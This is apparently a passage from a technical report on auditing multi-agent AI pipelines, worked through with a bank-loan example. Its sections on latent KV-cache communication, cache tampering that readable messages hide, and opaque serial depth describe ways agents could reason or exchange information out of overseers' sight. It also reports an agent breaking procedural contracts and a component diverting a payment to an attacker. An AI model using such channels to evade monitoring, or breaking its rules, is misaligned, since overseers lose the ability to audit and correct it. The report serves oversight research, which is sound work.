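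These results support giving one component an overview more than they support a memory that every agent can change. The centralised layout, in which agents exchanged messages only with the orchestrator, had the fewest omissions. More communication also brought errors such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments. The rate of these errors was 1.8% in the centralised layout and 12.4% in the hybrid one.

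The benefit also depends on the task. Centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could study different sources in parallel. On a planning game where each step depended on the previous one, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

### Three failures in one case file

Suppose the bank gives its components a shared case file. An agent reads the file, works for a few seconds or minutes, and then writes its result. Other agents can change the file in the meantime.

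The first failure is a stale read. The teacher's original form lists yearly expenses of $60,113, but she later sends a corrected form that adds $1,000 in rent. Her loan repayments would be $1,200 a year, including interest.

| Time | Agent | Action | Surplus in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reader | Records the figures from the original form | $1,355 (version 1) |
| 10:01 | Decider | Reads the file and starts work | $1,355 (version 1) |
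| 10:02 | Reader | Records the figures from the corrected form | $355 (version 2) |
| 10:03 | Decider | Approves, because $1,200 is less than $1,355 | $355 (version 2) |

The reader copied both forms accurately, and the approval follows from the figures in the decider's recorded input. That input matches something the reader wrote, so the orchestrator's row also passes. No step in the log is wrong, but the bank has approved a loan that its own file shows the teacher can't afford.

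A lost update can happen when two agents add to the same list of notes by writing back the whole list. The checker and a fraud agent both read an empty list. The checker writes "Contract ends in June". The fraud agent then writes "No fraud alerts", which replaces the checker's version, so the decider never receives the note about the contract. Each agent's log shows an empty list as input and one accurate note as output. The same fault occurs when two programs each read x before either writes its sum.

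The third failure, a false note, can happen even when agents work one at a time. A week earlier, another applicant from the teacher's school told the checker that her own contract would be renewed. The checker wrote in the team's permanent memory, "This school renews its one-year contracts." The decider now reads this note, concludes that the June date doesn't matter, approves the loan and adds "Renewal confirmed" to the case file. A reviewer later finds two notes that agree, with no sign that both come from one person's remark.

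The decider's approval follows from what it read. An auditor might object to the original note, but that note is in the log of a different application. Navale's test of a small model showed that even a one-line note can pass on an error.

### A catalogue of timing faults

Database engineers have long classified faults like stale reads and lost updates. Khan adapts their classification to agents, which differ from database transactions in three ways. An agent may take minutes between reading and writing, its tools may change while it works, and some of its actions, such as sending an email, are irreversible. Khan treats the lost update as the basic fault of an unprotected store and lists five others.

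| Fault | What happens | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent writes a result based on a value that another agent has since changed | The decider approves the loan using the old surplus |
| Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a tool that somebody removes before it acts | The checker calls a credit-score service that the bank has just switched off |
| Causal cascade | A result stands after somebody withdraws an earlier result that it relied on | The bank withdraws a faulty income check but not the approval based on it |
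| Tool-effect reordering | An agent's actions take effect in the wrong order | The payment goes out before the bank has registered the loan |
| Split view | Agents read copies of a store that don't match | Two deciders see different balances for one fund |

Stale generation has an exact definition. Suppose operation i reads an item at time rᵢ and writes its result at time wᵢ, while another agent's operation j writes to that item at time wⱼ. The fault occurs if

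rᵢ < wⱼ < wᵢ

and j wrote a different value from the one i had read. At the bank, these times are 10:01, 10:02 and 10:03, and the values are $1,355 and $355. Giving the decider a consistent snapshot of the file from 10:01 wouldn't help, because its figures were correct at that time. Something has to make sure that they are still current when it writes.

A shared store can avoid accepting results based on outdated information in two ways. With locking, an agent reserves an item before reading it, and nothing else can change the item until the agent has finished. With validation, agents work freely, but the store rejects a result if anything the agent read has since changed, and the agent has to start again.

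Khan used Verus, a tool for checking proofs about programs, to prove that locking and a strict form of validation both prevent stale generation. He also proved that his detectors for stale generation, phantom tools and reordered effects flag exactly the runs that meet the definitions of those faults. The detector for causal cascades can raise false alarms, because an ordinary log doesn't record which results depended on which. Further programs, also with proofs, prevent the other faults in the table except split view, which he handled only in a separate model with several copies of a store.

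These proofs concern the order of reads and writes, which ordinary software controls. They don't depend on what the language model writes, so they avoid the main obstacle to proving things about a pipeline. However, they assume that operations reach the store one at a time, which in practice depends on a standard software lock working correctly. They also don't cover false notes, which Khan treats as a separate problem because a made-up entry can still be up to date.

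### Tests with language models

Khan ran 900 sessions with GPT-4o, 100 for each combination of task and protection. The table shows how many had a stale generation.

| Task | No protection | Locking | Basic validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor and a reviewer work on one document | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A planner finishes before an executor starts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three agents pass along a support ticket | 33% | 0% | 3% |

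The remaining 3% came from sessions in which the middle agent read an old ticket and passed on its conclusion without writing to the store. Basic validation checks only agents that write, so it would also miss a decider that read the case file and sent its decision as a message. The bank would need the strict version, which checks agents that only read, too.

The table doesn't show the drawbacks of protection. In the document task, both methods prevented the fault by discarding the reviewer's contribution in every session. In later measurements, strict validation increased token use by about 8% on one task. Locking raised the cost of the ticket task to about 1.6 times the unprotected cost with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When many agents compete for the same items, each rejected result requires roughly one extra attempt.

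A stale read doesn't always affect the outcome. Khan tested this by giving agents the same prompt with the old value and then with the new one. In a controlled task, the priority an agent gave a ticket changed in 150 of 200 cases. In prompts taken from the recorded sessions, the new value changed all 43 of the reviewer's assessments and 18 of the engineer's 33 solutions, but none of the editor's 100 texts, which didn't depend on what the editor had read. The bank's decider is more like the reviewer, because it judges what is in the file.

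### Timing faults in existing software

Khan designed these tasks to produce or avoid conflicts, so the rates aren't estimates for ordinary use. But the faults also occur in software that people use. In deer-flow, a to-do list that was visible during a run vanished at the end because a later step overwrote it with an empty value. Khan reproduced the bug. He also ran six rounds in which four Letta agents added their next steps to a shared plan at the same time, and 18 of the 24 additions disappeared.

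A fault in LangGraph is more troubling for an auditor because it doesn't show up in the transcript. When a model requests several tool calls at once, LangGraph starts them all together. Khan gave models a job with five steps, beginning with creating a database and ending with sending live traffic to it. GPT-4o mini requested several calls at once in all 30 trials, and in 22 of them the calls took effect in the wrong order. In some runs, traffic went to a database that didn't exist yet. Llama 3.2 requested several calls at once in only three trials, two of which went wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided the problem because it always requested one call at a time.

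In all 33 trials with several calls, the transcript listed the results in the intended order, even though the calls had run out of order in 24 of them. Running the calls one at a time removed the fault. Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so the exact rate means little, but the experiment shows that a complete transcript can give the wrong order of events.

How often such faults occur depends on whether agents share anything they can change. Khan found no stale generations in 600 recorded runs from existing agent systems, but few of those runs had agents reading and changing the same data. His software couldn't convert the formats of another 642 runs. In six scenarios modelled on public examples for agent frameworks, he found the fault in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of 500 without one.

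### Which agent, and which step?

Auditors also need to know how well anyone can find the cause of a failure from a log. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests this with 184 failed runs of agent teams. A judge, usually a language model, has to name the agent responsible and the step at which the run went wrong. The logs contain only what each agent wrote, not what it read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that developers couldn't reliably identify the cause from such a log in at least 21% of these cases.

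They therefore collected 220 failures from three agent systems, along with each agent's full input, its tool calls, and the system's code and settings. Experts labelled the step at which each failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake but didn't, the experts labelled the step where it missed the mistake. At the bank, if the checker was supposed to look for omissions and missed one by the reader, the failure would be attributed to the checker.

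| What the judge received | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record, and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

Recording inputs and settings helped far more than being able to rerun the system, which let the judge correctly identify only about seven more steps across the 220 failures. Even when given everything, including the correct answer to the original task, the judge chose the wrong step two times out of three. Without that answer, which an auditor often won't have, accuracy with the full record fell to 59% for identifying the agent at fault and 26% for identifying the step.

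The task is still hard for more recent models. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, a 2026 study of six judges, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of failed software-engineering runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. An auditor could use such a model to decide where to start reading, but not to assign blame.

A model's internal activations may also contain information about a failure that is missing from its answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of a small Qwen model. On one set of failures, the classifier identified the step that caused the failure 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best method of asking the model directly.

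Tracing a failure is difficult partly because it may not have one correct cause. Before discussing it, Chen and colleagues' experts agreed only moderately on which step was at fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore collects several expert views of each failure instead of a single label. In the lost update at the bank, both agents wrote accurate notes, and the fault was in how the store combined them. Asking which agent was responsible would lead the bank to the wrong repair.

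Researchers can be certain which step caused a failure if they introduce the error themselves. For *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserted one error and let the run continue. They built 12,326 failures this way and, according to *ReCast* (2026), kept only errors that turned success into failure.

But inserted errors can be recognisable. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a simple classifier, reading one step's reasoning at a time, could identify the faulty step in 95–100% of the runs from two of the agent systems. On one of these systems, GPT-4.1 identified it in only 58.8% of runs. A high score on this benchmark may therefore reflect an ability to spot inserted text, which wouldn't help with a natural failure.

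### Testing a diagnosis by replay

Replay can test a diagnosis without relying on an expert's label. The auditor restores the system to its state just before the suspected step, replaces that step and lets the run continue. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if changing it turns failure into success. Because a language model may behave differently each time, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) compares how often each outcome occurs. It also divides responsibility when several steps contributed, though its tests used artificial failures with known causes.

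A run may succeed the second time by luck, so a fair test needs a comparison. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, replay the original action as a placebo. If aₜ is the action at step t and a′ is the proposed replacement, the score is

score(t, a′) = success rate after a′ − success rate after replaying aₜ.

They continue the run five times for each. Their test environment is a simulated online shop, where an agent issues refunds, handles recalls and corrects stock records. Before every test, they rerun all the earlier actions and check that each result matches the recorded one exactly.

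On 62 failures, the best of 13 recent models proposed replacements that raised the success rate by 51.3 points. Five of the failures were not fixed by any model. One strong model scored 17.1 points lower when it had to change the last possible step than when it could choose the step freely. On older benchmarks, by contrast, always blaming the last step is right 67–96% of the time, according to a result that Canale and Soulis cite.

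*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) helps explain that pattern. In most of the failures it replayed, the agent left something undone rather than taking a decisive wrong action, so the label marks the point near the end where the agent gave up.

A successful replacement shows that changing a step could have saved the run, but the original cause may lie elsewhere, because a later agent can often compensate for an earlier mistake. Canale and Soulis also used only failures that happened consistently, and their runs had a single agent. With several agents, a stale read or lost update may depend on two of them overlapping by a few seconds. If the bank reran its agents one after another, the teacher's missing note would reappear and the auditor would find nothing wrong.

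### What a log must record

To reproduce such failures, a log has to record the store's history as well as each agent's work. Khan's records and those of Chen and colleagues cover most of what is needed:

- the agent's full context, instructions, settings and available tools
- each item it read, including the version
- each item it wrote, including the version that this created
- the order in which reads and writes reached the store
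- every tool call and result, and the order in which the calls took effect
- the agent's output, including any result that the system later rejected or withdrew

The store has to assign the version numbers and record their order, because an agent can't see what others do while it is working. The stale read is then obvious, since the decider read version 1 but wrote its decision after version 2 existed. The lost update is visible too, because both agents started from the same version of the list and the second agent's write replaced the first's.

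An auditor can check for both faults by requiring that, whenever an agent writes, every item it read is still at the version it read. Decisions and messages must count as writes, or agents could avoid the rule by not writing to the store. If each write happens in a single step and every write passes, the result is the same as if the agents had taken turns in the order of their writes. The auditor can then treat the run as a sequence of separate steps, despite the shared store. The rule is stricter than necessary, because it rejects a decision even when the only change to a file the agent read was a spelling correction.

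Recording outputs matters because an auditor may not be able to reproduce them. During a replay, the auditor can use the recorded outputs up to the step under test and needs the model only for the later steps. Even those steps may become impossible to run if the model is withdrawn. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, so Kim, Gu and colleagues couldn't run it on two of their six benchmarks.

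A false note can pass every version check, so each note should also link to the documents or earlier notes that support it. The reviewer could then trace "Renewal confirmed" back to the note about the school, and from there to one applicant's remark. If the bank later withdrew that note, the links would also show which other decisions might need review.

Such links can be incomplete if the agents write them, since a model may not report everything that influenced it. From the log, an auditor can tell which notes the decider could read, but not which ones affected its decision. The auditor can test whether a given note did by replaying the decision several times with it and several times without it. If the decider approves the teacher's loan in nine runs out of ten with the note and in one out of ten without it, the note almost certainly affected the decision, whether or not the decider mentioned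 it.

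## Components that share internal activations instead of text

A shared case file holds text, so an auditor who finds the right version can read what each component read. Components can also share a model's internal activations, usually by passing on its KV cache. When a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a key and a value for every token (a word or piece of a word). When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to decide how much weight to give each earlier token's value. It stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Passing this cache to another model instead of a written message is a form of latent communication.

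### How one model hands its cache to another

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe LatentMAS, a system in which only the last agent writes any text. One version has a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, all running on the same open-weight model. It works like this:

1. The planner reads the question and its own instructions, which fills its cache.
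2. A model would normally now choose a token and use that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, as its next input. The planner instead feeds the output of its last layer back in as the next input, after a fixed matrix has adjusted it to resemble an ordinary embedding. It can repeat this up to 80 times. Zou and colleagues call these outputs latent thoughts, and their keys and values also go into the cache.
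3. The software copies the planner's keys and values from every layer and puts them in front of the critic's own, layer by layer. The critic then continues as if it had processed everything the planner did.
4. The critic and the refiner repeat steps 2 and 3, each passing on a longer cache, and the solver writes the answer.

None of this requires training. Zou and colleagues call the handover "lossless" because they proved that the recipient produces the same output as it would if it received the sender's inputs and latent thoughts directly and recomputed the cache. The proof doesn't cover whether the recipient benefits from this information.

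On nine benchmarks, LatentMAS scored 2.8% higher on average than the same four agents exchanging text. It also ran four times as fast and generated 70.8% fewer tokens. In a second layout, where specialists report to a summariser, the average score gain was 4.6%.

Different models can't normally exchange caches, because their layers differ in number and size and represent information differently. Some developers therefore train an adapter. *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes one that maps the sender's cache into the recipient's internal layers, so the recipient doesn't have to process the sender's text token by token.

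The log contains nothing an auditor can read between the question and the answer. It can still be complete, because the software could save every cache, or save the inputs and recompute the caches later with the same model and settings. But a step-by-step audit also has to check each step, and nobody can compare a list of numbers with a loan application the way they would compare a summary. LatentMAS has a debug mode that turns latent thoughts into text, though the auditor would then need evidence that this translation leaves nothing out.

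### How much a cache can hold

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 17. Suppose a model has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128, and stores 16-bit numbers. Its cache for one token then takes up

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 16 = 1,048,576 bits,

where the 2 counts the key and the value. That is about 63,000 times as much as the token itself.

A cache's storage size only sets an upper limit on how much meaning it conveys. If the sender's computation isn't random, the same text always produces the same cache, so there can't be more possible caches than possible texts. Most of those million bits restate the text in a form the model can use quickly.

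The cache's coverage matters more than its size. At the bank, the reader can leave the applicant's nationality out of its summary, but its cache covers the whole application, including the nationality. Passing on only the summary's part of the cache wouldn't be enough to fix this. The reader computed those keys and values while attending to the application, so they may carry information that isn't in the summary's text.

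Sharing a cache is harmless if the cache covers only text that the recipient was supposed to read anyway, starting from the first token. Sharing it then only saves computation, and an auditor who has the text has everything relevant. The model copies in iterated amplification shared activations in this way.

### Swapping one question's cache for another's

If agents do better with a shared cache, they may be using what it contains about the question. But any well-formed cache might help, for instance by putting the recipient into a state in which it reasons better. In August 2026, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, separated these explanations by giving the recipient the cache from a different question. They measured

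τ = P(correct with its own question's cache) − P(correct with another question's cache).

They reshuffled the caches within each batch of questions, so both conditions used the same caches and differed only in which question each cache was paired with. If τ is zero, the question-specific information in the cache made no difference to accuracy. In further conditions, they replaced the cache with zeros or with random numbers that had the same average and spread.

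They began with a task that the recipient couldn't do alone. The sender saw four made-up facts of the form "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and the recipient had to say which of the four names went with a given word. With LatentMAS on the model Qwen3-8B, the recipient got all 500 questions right in each of three runs. When the cache came from facts that couldn't answer the question, the recipient was right 24% of the time, about the same as guessing. With another question's cache, it was right only 11% of the time, because it tended to give the other question's answer. This shows that the cache carried specific information and that the recipient relied on it even when it was misleading.

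The result was similar for four other models, although Mistral-Nemo-12B reached only 84–86% with the right cache. It also held when the facts appeared in short paragraphs of prose.

Cheng and colleagues then used three ordinary benchmarks, where every agent sees the question: GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science) and MedQA (medicine). The table compares their results with the gains Zou and colleagues had reported for the same models and benchmarks, all in percentage points.

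| Model and benchmark | Reported gain over agents exchanging text | Own question's cache minus another's (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.6 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, ARC-Challenge | −0.3 | 0.0 |

In six of the seven cases, the right cache had no detectable advantage over the wrong one. In the seventh, the right cache scored 1.5 points higher, about half of the claimed average gain of 2.8, and in that case LatentMAS had done worse than text. Statistical tests ruled out an effect as large as 2.8 points in all seven. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the right cache scored about a point lower than the wrong one on both benchmarks tested, but the tests couldn't rule out an effect of 2.8 points.

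These results show that a higher benchmark score isn't evidence that the agents are exchanging useful thoughts. They don't show that LatentMAS is no better than text, because the audit didn't compare the two. On MedQA, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. Testing only with zeros would have made the cache's contents seem very important. Cheng and colleagues report that a concurrent audit of LatentMAS, by Zhang and Emu, also concluded that overall accuracy doesn't reveal what a latent message contributes.

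They also tested two other systems on the task with made-up facts. C2C uses a trained adapter, here from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B. KVComm passes on only some layers, here 11 of 36.

| System | Correct with own question's cache | Correct with another question's cache |
|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% |
| C2C | 23% | 23% |

C2C's adapter conveyed no detectable information about the facts, and KVComm conveyed some. An auditor therefore can't assume that a wide channel carries a lot of information. However, each system ran in only one configuration, and a different adapter might convey more.

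A factored pipeline is more like the task with made-up facts than like the benchmarks, because its components are supposed to have different information. The bank's decider never sees the application, so a cache from the reader could strongly influence its decisions. The bank could also use the swap to test this influence without reading the cache. It would give the decider the cache from an application that differs only in nationality, keep everything else the same, and compare the decisions over many runs.

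### Why developers may want to share caches anyway

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) suggests that sharing caches can help when each agent holds part of the evidence. Several specialist agents received different pieces of evidence, and a coordinator combined them. On 65 questions from HiddenBench, a test of this kind of reasoning, the coordinator got 22 exactly right when it received the specialists' caches and 15 when it received text. The difference in exact answers could be chance, but the gain was clearer on a measure that gives partial credit. Caches also did better with a larger model and on a second benchmark. When the researchers removed a specialist with essential evidence, 10 of 21 correct answers changed, so some answers depended on that specialist's cache.

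The caches took up about 279 megabytes per question. At the precision models usually use, that corresponds to about 1,900 tokens, which would take up only a few kilobytes as text. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) selects which layers to pass on to reduce the amount of data, and *SkillMem* (2026) builds on LatentMAS by adding an external memory of skills.

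Using caches saves time and tokens whether or not the latent thoughts are useful. A developer who pays for every generated token has a reason to use caches even if accuracy stays the same, so the audit by Cheng and colleagues removes only part of the incentive.

### When the readable message and the cache disagree

As a compromise, each specialist in Brito and Baquero's system sends a short readable message along with the cache, and a verifier checks the messages. But the coordinator also uses the cache, which the verifier can't read. If the cache changes and the message doesn't, the message can look plausible while the answer is wrong. Corrupted caches reduced the coordinator's accuracy to almost zero, and checking the messages didn't reveal the corruption. A check for unusually large numbers in the cache stopped crude changes, but not changes designed to stay within the normal range.

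An ordinary cryptographic check worked better. The software used a secret key to compute a short code from the cache, the readable message, and the identities of the specialist and the model. If the cache changes later, the code no longer matches. The check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. It can't detect a misleading cache that the specialist produced, because the code will match that cache.

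*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) proposes a watermark embedded in the cache itself. The sender makes tiny changes to 16 of the 128 numbers in each key and value, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. A verifier with the secret key measures how closely the cache matches the expected pattern and accepts the cache if the score is above 0.01. In 1,500 handovers, genuine caches scored at least 0.291, and checks with the wrong secret key never scored above 0.007. The watermark had no significant effect on accuracy.

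This is strong evidence that the watermark identifies who produced a cache, but much weaker evidence that the verifier would detect tampering. Although Beheshti and Xu report 100% detection, "detected" in these tests meant that the watermark was still present, and a verifier can catch tampering only if the watermark disappears. In one test, tampering cut the pipeline's accuracy from 92.4% to zero, yet the average score was still 0.291. Even the most heavily altered caches averaged 0.036, so they too would pass under the rule that accepts any score above 0.01.

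Comparing scores layer by layer is more promising. When the researchers altered 17 of the 36 layers, the scores fell in exactly those layers. But they found this by comparing altered and unaltered versions of 500 caches, and a verifier in a working pipeline would have only the version it received. It would therefore need data on how much the scores normally vary.

KVMARK does let an auditor check whether an agent passed on what it received, though not whether the agent made good use of it. Each agent adds to the cache without changing the earlier part, so the planner's watermark should still be present when the cache reaches the last agent. The watermark was present in all 500 normal runs, but in only 3 of 500 runs in which the critic discarded its input and made something up.

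### Recovering private information from a cache

*LCGuard* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model trained to reconstruct an agent's private inputs can do so from the caches that agents share. The protection it proposes, also called LCGuard, transforms each cache before an agent shares it. Two models train against each other. One learns to recover the private inputs, and the other learns a transformation that prevents this while keeping the cache useful for the task.

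The table shows results for four agents on Qwen3-4B, tested on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of situations where agents should keep something confidential.

| Protection | Success in recovering private inputs | Helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (LatentMAS) | 87% | 0.78 |
| PrivAct, which trains agents to follow privacy rules | 85% | 0.61 |
| ADAPT, which adds noise | 33% | 0.29 |
| LCGuard, trained on each handover separately | 26% | 0.65 |
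| LCGuard, trained on the whole system | 22% | 0.71 |

PrivAct raised a separate privacy score from 0.42 to 0.82 but made the private inputs only slightly harder to recover. The bank could have the same problem if it trained its reader never to mention nationality and then let it share its cache. An auditor who checked only the reader's text would see an improvement, even though nationality might still be recoverable from the cache.

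LCGuard's protection improved by a few percentage points when its training allowed for an adversary who sees all the caches together instead of one at a time. The earlier XOR example showed why this can matter, but here most of the protection came from treating the handovers separately.

The protection is far from complete, since the adversary still succeeded more than a fifth of the time and a better one might succeed more often. The figures also need checking. For one of the three models in the main results, every method has the same recovery and helpfulness figures on two different benchmarks, which suggests a copying error.

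### Opaque serial depth

Sharing activations also affects how much reasoning a system can do without writing anything down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah proposed a measure of this in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computations, each depending on the one before, that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as text.

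An ordinary language model has a low opaque serial depth because each chain ends when the model writes a token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate it for a standard model as

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, S is the length of the text, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 32 layers, d = 4,096 and a text of 32,768 tokens, the depth is 32 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 2,560. It stays at 2,560 however long the model reasons in text, and however many such models exchange written messages.

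Latent thoughts remove this limit because the last layer's output goes back to the first layer without becoming text. If three agents on this model each produce 40 latent thoughts and pass on their caches, the longest chain runs through the model about 120 times, which gives a depth of about 300,000. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

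The depth measure treats text as interpretable only if its tokens still have roughly the role they had when the model learned to predict human writing. A developer therefore couldn't lower the depth by encoding activations as strings of words and decoding them on arrival. However, the measure ignores whether further training has made a model's text harder to understand, so that developers can calculate it before they train a model. This means a low depth doesn't rule out hidden information in messages that look ordinary.

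Activations may sometimes be readable. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a Google DeepMind model that repeatedly refines a block of text and carries activations from one round to the next. They concluded that the model keeps most of the transparency of written reasoning, but that future models with other designs or training might not. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that methods for reading activations can fully replace readable reasoning, and expect them to work less well on larger models.

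### What companies disclose

In September 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asked AI companies to publish regular, externally verified information about whether their designs allow reasoning or communication in activations. Its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* asks them to report opaque serial depth and, ideally, whether agents communicate in activations, store shared memories in them, or receive parts of each other's caches. Sheffield and colleagues developed their version of the depth measure at Redwood to support the proposal.

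The reports would cover internal models as well as released ones, if they are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outside evaluators wouldn't have to see the designs. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements to them.

The request for information about caches is necessary because depth can miss this kind of sharing. Redwood Research notes that agents could exchange parts of their caches in worrying ways while adding little depth. This adds little depth because the recipient's tenth layer, for example, reads keys and values from the sender's tenth layer, so the chain of computations continues upwards from there instead of starting again at the bottom. If agents only read text and pass on their caches, without any latent thoughts, a chain through ten agents is hardly longer than a chain through one. A reader could pass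 an applicant's nationality to a decider this way with little change to the system's depth.

OpenAI's public statements show the same gap. After reports that its model Astra might run some of its layers several times for each token, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the computation graph for its frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The LessWrong post *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026) objects that his statement doesn't specify how the model's cache is organised, or whether the figure covers one token or a whole run. In some designs that repeat layers, later repetitions write to parts of the cache that earlier repetitions read for the next token, so the chain of computation can grow with the length of the text. The commentary *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*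 takes Astra to have a less worrying design, which passes nothing between tokens beyond what an ordinary model does.

This discussion is about reasoning within a single model. Pachocki's statement doesn't address whether agents exchange activations, and it is compatible with agents that pass each other caches of ordinary text.

Companies already move caches between machines. Brito and Baquero describe serving systems, including DistServe and Mooncake, that store, transfer and reuse caches to answer requests more efficiently. These systems show that the infrastructure exists, but they aren't evidence that any product's agents communicate through caches. The agent systems in the experiments above are research systems built on open-weight models.

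A bank that runs such models on its own machines controls the software that starts each component, so it can check whether the components share caches and prevent them from doing so. If the bank buys an agent service instead, the log it receives may contain a readable message for every step even though the components also exchange caches, and only the provider can tell the bank whether they do.

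## Contracts and information-flow rules for agent pipelines

Auditors who can't detect every influence between components can ask developers to restrict the connections. If the restrictions are strict enough, checking each component separately may again support a conclusion about the whole pipeline. Researchers have tried restricting language-model agents with contracts like those used for ordinary programs and with information-flow rules, which limit what data can affect.

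### Contracts on an agent's tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, software that checks an agent's tool calls against a set of contracts. A tool call is a request to do something outside the model, such as making a payment. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent's behaviour, much as in rely/guarantee reasoning.

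The bank might write a contract for an agent that pays out loans. The assumption could be that the approval service returns valid records. The guarantee could be that the agent pays only after an approval, never pays more than $5,000, and sends a confirmation after every payment. Xiao and colleagues write such rules as formulas that combine yes-or-no tests, such as "the agent called the payment tool", with words about time, such as "always" and "eventually". The rule about confirmations becomes

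always (payment → eventually confirmation).

ContrAgent turns each formula into a small machine that reads the agent's actions one at a time and tracks whether the agent can still satisfy the formula. The checking uses no language model, so the same actions always get the same verdict.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IDLE | The assumption has failed for good, so the guarantee no longer applies | The approval service returned an invalid record |
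| FAIL | The agent has broken the guarantee for good, and the assumption may still be true | The agent paid before any approval |
| ACTIVE | Neither has happened, but the agent may still have something to do | The agent has paid but hasn't yet sent a confirmation |

If the run ends before the agent sends the confirmation, ACTIVE becomes FAIL. An auditor should look for IDLE verdicts as well as failures, because if every contract in a pipeline is IDLE, no agent has broken its contract but no guarantee applies.

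ContrAgent can review finished logs or block forbidden calls during a run. Xiao and colleagues tested blocking with an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking, where written procedures allow some tasks and forbid others.

| Protection | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
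| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedures in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

With a weaker model, putting the procedures in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

The contracts did less well on recorded runs from 23 models, catching about 75% of the unsafe runs. The individual tests were almost always accurate, so Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contracts didn't cover.

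Contracts can also reveal that an agent broke rules while reaching the correct result. On τ²-bench, another set of customer-service tasks, Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the area, but it completed no task four times without breaking a contract. A compliance score can depend heavily on one minor rule. Nearly all of Claude's successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three areas four times with no violation.

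ContrAgent treats the other agents in a pipeline as part of each agent's environment. It can check whether contracts contradict each other, but Xiao and colleagues leave combining contracts across agents to future work.

### Seven conditions for a chain of components

In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) address composition for a chain of components that ends in an action. In their example, a policy component approves a payment to a merchant identified by a nickname. The next component should replace the nickname with the merchant's account number, but it inserts an attacker's number and signs the result. The signature is genuine, and the permit the system then issues matches the payment exactly. Every local check passes because none of them verifies that the account belongs to the merchant.

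Suppose the bank adds a component that looks up the applicant's account number and asks the payment system to transfer the loan. Zheng and Yang give seven conditions that together ensure every payment traces back to a valid permission, even if the language models try to misuse the pipeline.

| Condition | At the bank | Failure it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated origin | A trusted system signs a permission for this application, with a limit of $5,000 | A component starts a payment on its own authority |
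| Compatible contracts | The decider requires the checker's guarantee that the figures match the documents | The decider works from unverified figures |
| Continuity | A trusted directory confirms the account number, and the amount stays the same | A component swaps the account or changes the amount |
| No added authority | Text in an application can't raise the limit, and summarising it doesn't make it trusted | A claim from the applicant becomes a verified fact when a component repeats it |
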